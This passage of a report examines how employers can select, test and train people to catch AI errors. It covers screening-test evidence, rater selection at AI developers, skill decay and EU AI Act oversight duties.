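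Critics object to leaving out the correction, and say that the new figure for mental ability doesn't account for job complexity. Existing staff may be similar in ability because earlier interviews favoured able people, in which case the true figure lies between the two estimates. Sackett and colleagues prefer to make no correction when nobody knows how large it should be.

A bigger uncertainty for AI review is that these figures measure how well the methods predict overall job performance, which researchers usually judge by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor can see that a reviewer is quick and pleasant to work with, but not the silent defects the reviewer missed. The gains in the table therefore depend on the methods predicting missed errors as well as they predict ratings, which few employers have tested.

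Job-specific tests also have drawbacks. In American data, Black candidates score on average 0.67 standard deviations below White candidates on work samples, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. An employer therefore needs to check that each part of a test reflects the job. Work samples are also unsuitable for beginners who will learn the skill after they are hired. For a new kind of AI review, it may make more sense to train candidates briefly before testing them.

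### Tests built for inspection and monitoring

In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave US Transportation Security Administration officers a short work-sample test on a tablet. The officers searched 72 simulated X-ray images of bags and tapped any prohibited item. Those who did better on the test were also faster and more accurate at the real checkpoint.

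This is closer to what an employer needs than a laboratory result, because the outcome was performance at work. However, the people tested were already officers, so the result doesn't directly show how well the test would sort applicants. The conference poster *Predicting airport screening officers visual search competency with a rapid assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2017) discloses that Mitroff and Sharpe co-own a company that assesses aviation security staff. *Informing Aviation Security Workforce Assessment and Selection Amidst the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mitroff and Sharpe, 2021) proposes using the test on both new and current staff.

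Rejecting only the worst scorers on such a test usually gains little. If an airport turns away the lowest fifth, the people it keeps score an average of 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. If the test's correlation with detection is 0.33 and detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detection rises by about 1.2 points, compared with 4.6 for hiring only the top fifth. Rejecting the worst gains more when a few people perform far below the rest. If one officer in ten catches 10% of threats and everyone else catches 60%, removing that tenth raises the average from 55% to 60%.

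*Vigilant Warrior™* (Weldon and Shingledecker, 2009) describes a 45-minute set of tests for monitoring jobs, including a 12-minute vigilance task. The validation study appears to be the battlefield experiment with 462 people described earlier, but the paper also reports what each kind of measure contributed to predicting sensitivity (d′) during an hour-long watch. Three versions of the watch required people to remember a standard. One of these added cues, and another added a second task.

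| Source, in the order entered | Watch with comparison on screen | Three watches from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the watch | – | 10% |
| Reasoning and vocabulary tests | 9% | 15% |
| 12-minute vigilance task | 20% | 12% |
| Engagement reported after that task | 4% | 1% |
| Total variance explained | 33% | 39% |

In the watches that relied on memory, measured differences between people explained 28% of the variance, nearly three times as much as the version of the task did. This is some of the best evidence for selecting reviewers. However, all three versions used the same display and lasted equally long, and a wider range of tasks would probably have increased the task's share.

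Weldon and Shingledecker call the short vigilance task the most powerful predictor. This is clear for the first watch but less so for the others, because there the reasoning and vocabulary tests were entered into the calculation first, and any predictive power they shared with the vigilance task was attributed to them. The personality measures were unrelated to performance. Weldon's company developed the tests, so an independent trial in a real monitoring job would be more convincing.

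### Building a work sample for AI review

An employer can build a similar test from its AI system's mistakes. The employer first collects real errors, including ones that customers found months later. Two experts then independently check that each one is an error and that the other test items are correct, since otherwise a candidate could lose marks for a right answer. Candidates get the tools and time they would have on the job. The score has to penalize false alarms as well as reward caught errors, or someone who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

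Such a collection leaves out errors that nobody has found. The employer can find some of them by having specialists re-examine a random sample of approved work in far more depth than usual.

Trying the test on current reviewers shows which items separate strong reviewers from weak ones. An error that nearly everyone misses, like the back-to-back classes in the silent-defect experiment, does little to rank candidates. The employer should still record it, because new hires will probably miss it too.

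The number of errors needed depends on how much people differ. If p is the average detection rate, s the standard deviation of people's true rates (both as proportions) and R the reliability wanted, then roughly

number of errors = [R / (1 − R)] × [p(1 − p) − s²] / s²

With an average detection rate of 60%, this gives:

| True spread between candidates | Errors for a reliability of 0.5 | Errors for a reliability of 0.8 |
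|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 | 380 |
| 10 points | 23 | 92 |
| 17 points | 7 | 29 |

The errors should come from separate pieces of work, because ten errors in one program would mostly show whether a candidate understood that program.

A test needs 184 items to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the spread among reviewers is 10 points and half the items contain errors. That takes 46 minutes if each item is a short answer that needs 15 seconds to review. If each item is a change to a program that needs five minutes, the test takes more than 15 hours, and few applicants would sit through it.

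A shorter test is often good enough for hiring, because validity falls only with the square root of reliability. If a perfectly reliable version would have a validity of 0.6, the version containing 92 errors has a validity of 0.54 and the version containing 23 has 0.42. Hiring the top fifth then gains 7.5 points with the long test and 5.9 with the short one, which is nearly four-fifths of the benefit with a quarter of the questions.

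The short test is too rough for judging one person because their measured detection rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. To make decisions about individual staff, an employer can plant errors in their daily work and combine the results over several months. Airports already use threat image projection this way, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

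The test also needs to be kept up to date, because the AI's errors can change and answers leak to later candidates. QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, which certifies airport screeners, gets new images every year as threats change. AI systems can change faster than that. If a new model stops making rounding errors but starts inventing refund rules, a test full of rounding errors will select people for a skill they no longer need.

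Each new version should keep some old items so that the employer can compare results. If average scores fall from 60% to 50% but candidates do as well as before on the shared items, the drop is due to harder new errors rather than weaker candidates.

### How AI developers choose their raters

AI developers have used work samples to choose reviewers since the early days of training chatbots on human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. As a test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request and wrote replies to delicate questions. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third.

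The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not taken it agreed on 77%. The screened contractors were therefore not visibly more consistent, but they may still have been better raters, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

Meta set four tests for the people who rated answers for its Llama 2 model in 2023. One had 31 questions, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. If the questions are equally hard, someone who would agree 90% of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of failing, and someone who would agree 80% of the time has nearly a one in four chance of passing. Using several tests reduces these mistakes. Content managers also checked the raters' work by hand and gave them feedback.

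As models took on professional work, developers began to recruit specialists. For GDPval, a 2025 set of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI used professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. They had to pass an interview and a quiz. Two graders comparing the same pieces of work still agreed only about 71% of the time, partly because the pieces were sometimes nearly equal in quality.

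The four-year rule can be useful even though years of experience predict performance poorly. It can keep out people who would not recognise an error in a legal brief or a nursing plan, even if a fifteenth year adds almost nothing. These developers mostly tested whether raters agree with the company or with one another. A test with known errors would be more useful for hiring reviewers, because it can reveal mistakes that both the raters and the company's own staff would make.

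### What training can and can't do

Training works best when reviewers lack specific, teachable knowledge. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, had people search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. They became faster and better at telling bags with knives from bags without. Eye-movement recordings showed that all of the gain in sensitivity came from recognising knives better when they looked at them, not from getting better at looking in the right places.

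Part of the new skill also applied only to the knives they had practised on. An employer that trains reviewers on last year's AI errors may get a similar result. If training raises detection from 50% to 75% for practised kinds of error and to 55% for others, and the practised kinds make up 40% of real errors, overall detection rises to 63%. A test made only of practised errors would show a gain of 25 percentage points instead of 13. The employer should leave some kinds of error out of the training and test reviewers on those.

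Airports combine selection with training. Many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains that screeners then need computer-based practice, at the start and throughout their careers, to reach and keep a high detection rate. International rules require this practice. An employer comparing the cost of training with the cost of a redesign should therefore include refresher courses.

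General training in how to supervise AI has a weaker record. Sterz and colleagues describe its benefits as inconsistent, and after 20 hours of instruction, the doctors in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors. Knowing that AI can be wrong isn't enough for a doctor to identify which suggestion is wrong. Selecting reviewers makes more sense when differences between them persist after good training, as they seem to among people who compare faces.

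### Skills that fade

The job can also weaken the skill that an employer selected or trained people for. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after the clinics introduced it.

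| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with a precancerous growth found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that doctors found these growths in about a fifth fewer patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so experience didn't prevent the decline.

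The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the later period, doctors found growths in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original rate. If the AI helped at all, this hints that the later patients had fewer growths or that the clinics were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's help.

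Either explanation is a problem for an employer that relies on people to catch what the AI misses, because a reviewer who passed an unaided test at hiring may not pass it a year later. Regular work without AI might preserve the skill, and repeating the test would show whether it does. Differences between reviewers come partly from the task, since two equally able people could end up with different levels of skill if one uses AI every day and the other doesn't.

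### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable reviewers to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults and stay aware of automation bias. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

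Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For some systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, includes exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

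These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

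Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires "necessary" competence for high-risk systems, but does not specify how many errors a competent reviewer should catch.

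That gap lets companies rely on paperwork. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked about Article 26(2) often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

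The split also lets each side blame the other for a missed error, since the provider doesn't choose the reviewers and the deployer often can't change the interface. Testing the deployer's own reviewers on the provider's system with planted errors would give both sides evidence. If reviewers miss most of the errors while using the system but recognise them when shown them, the provider needs to fix the design. If they don't recognise the errors even when shown them, the deployer has assigned the wrong people or trained them too little.
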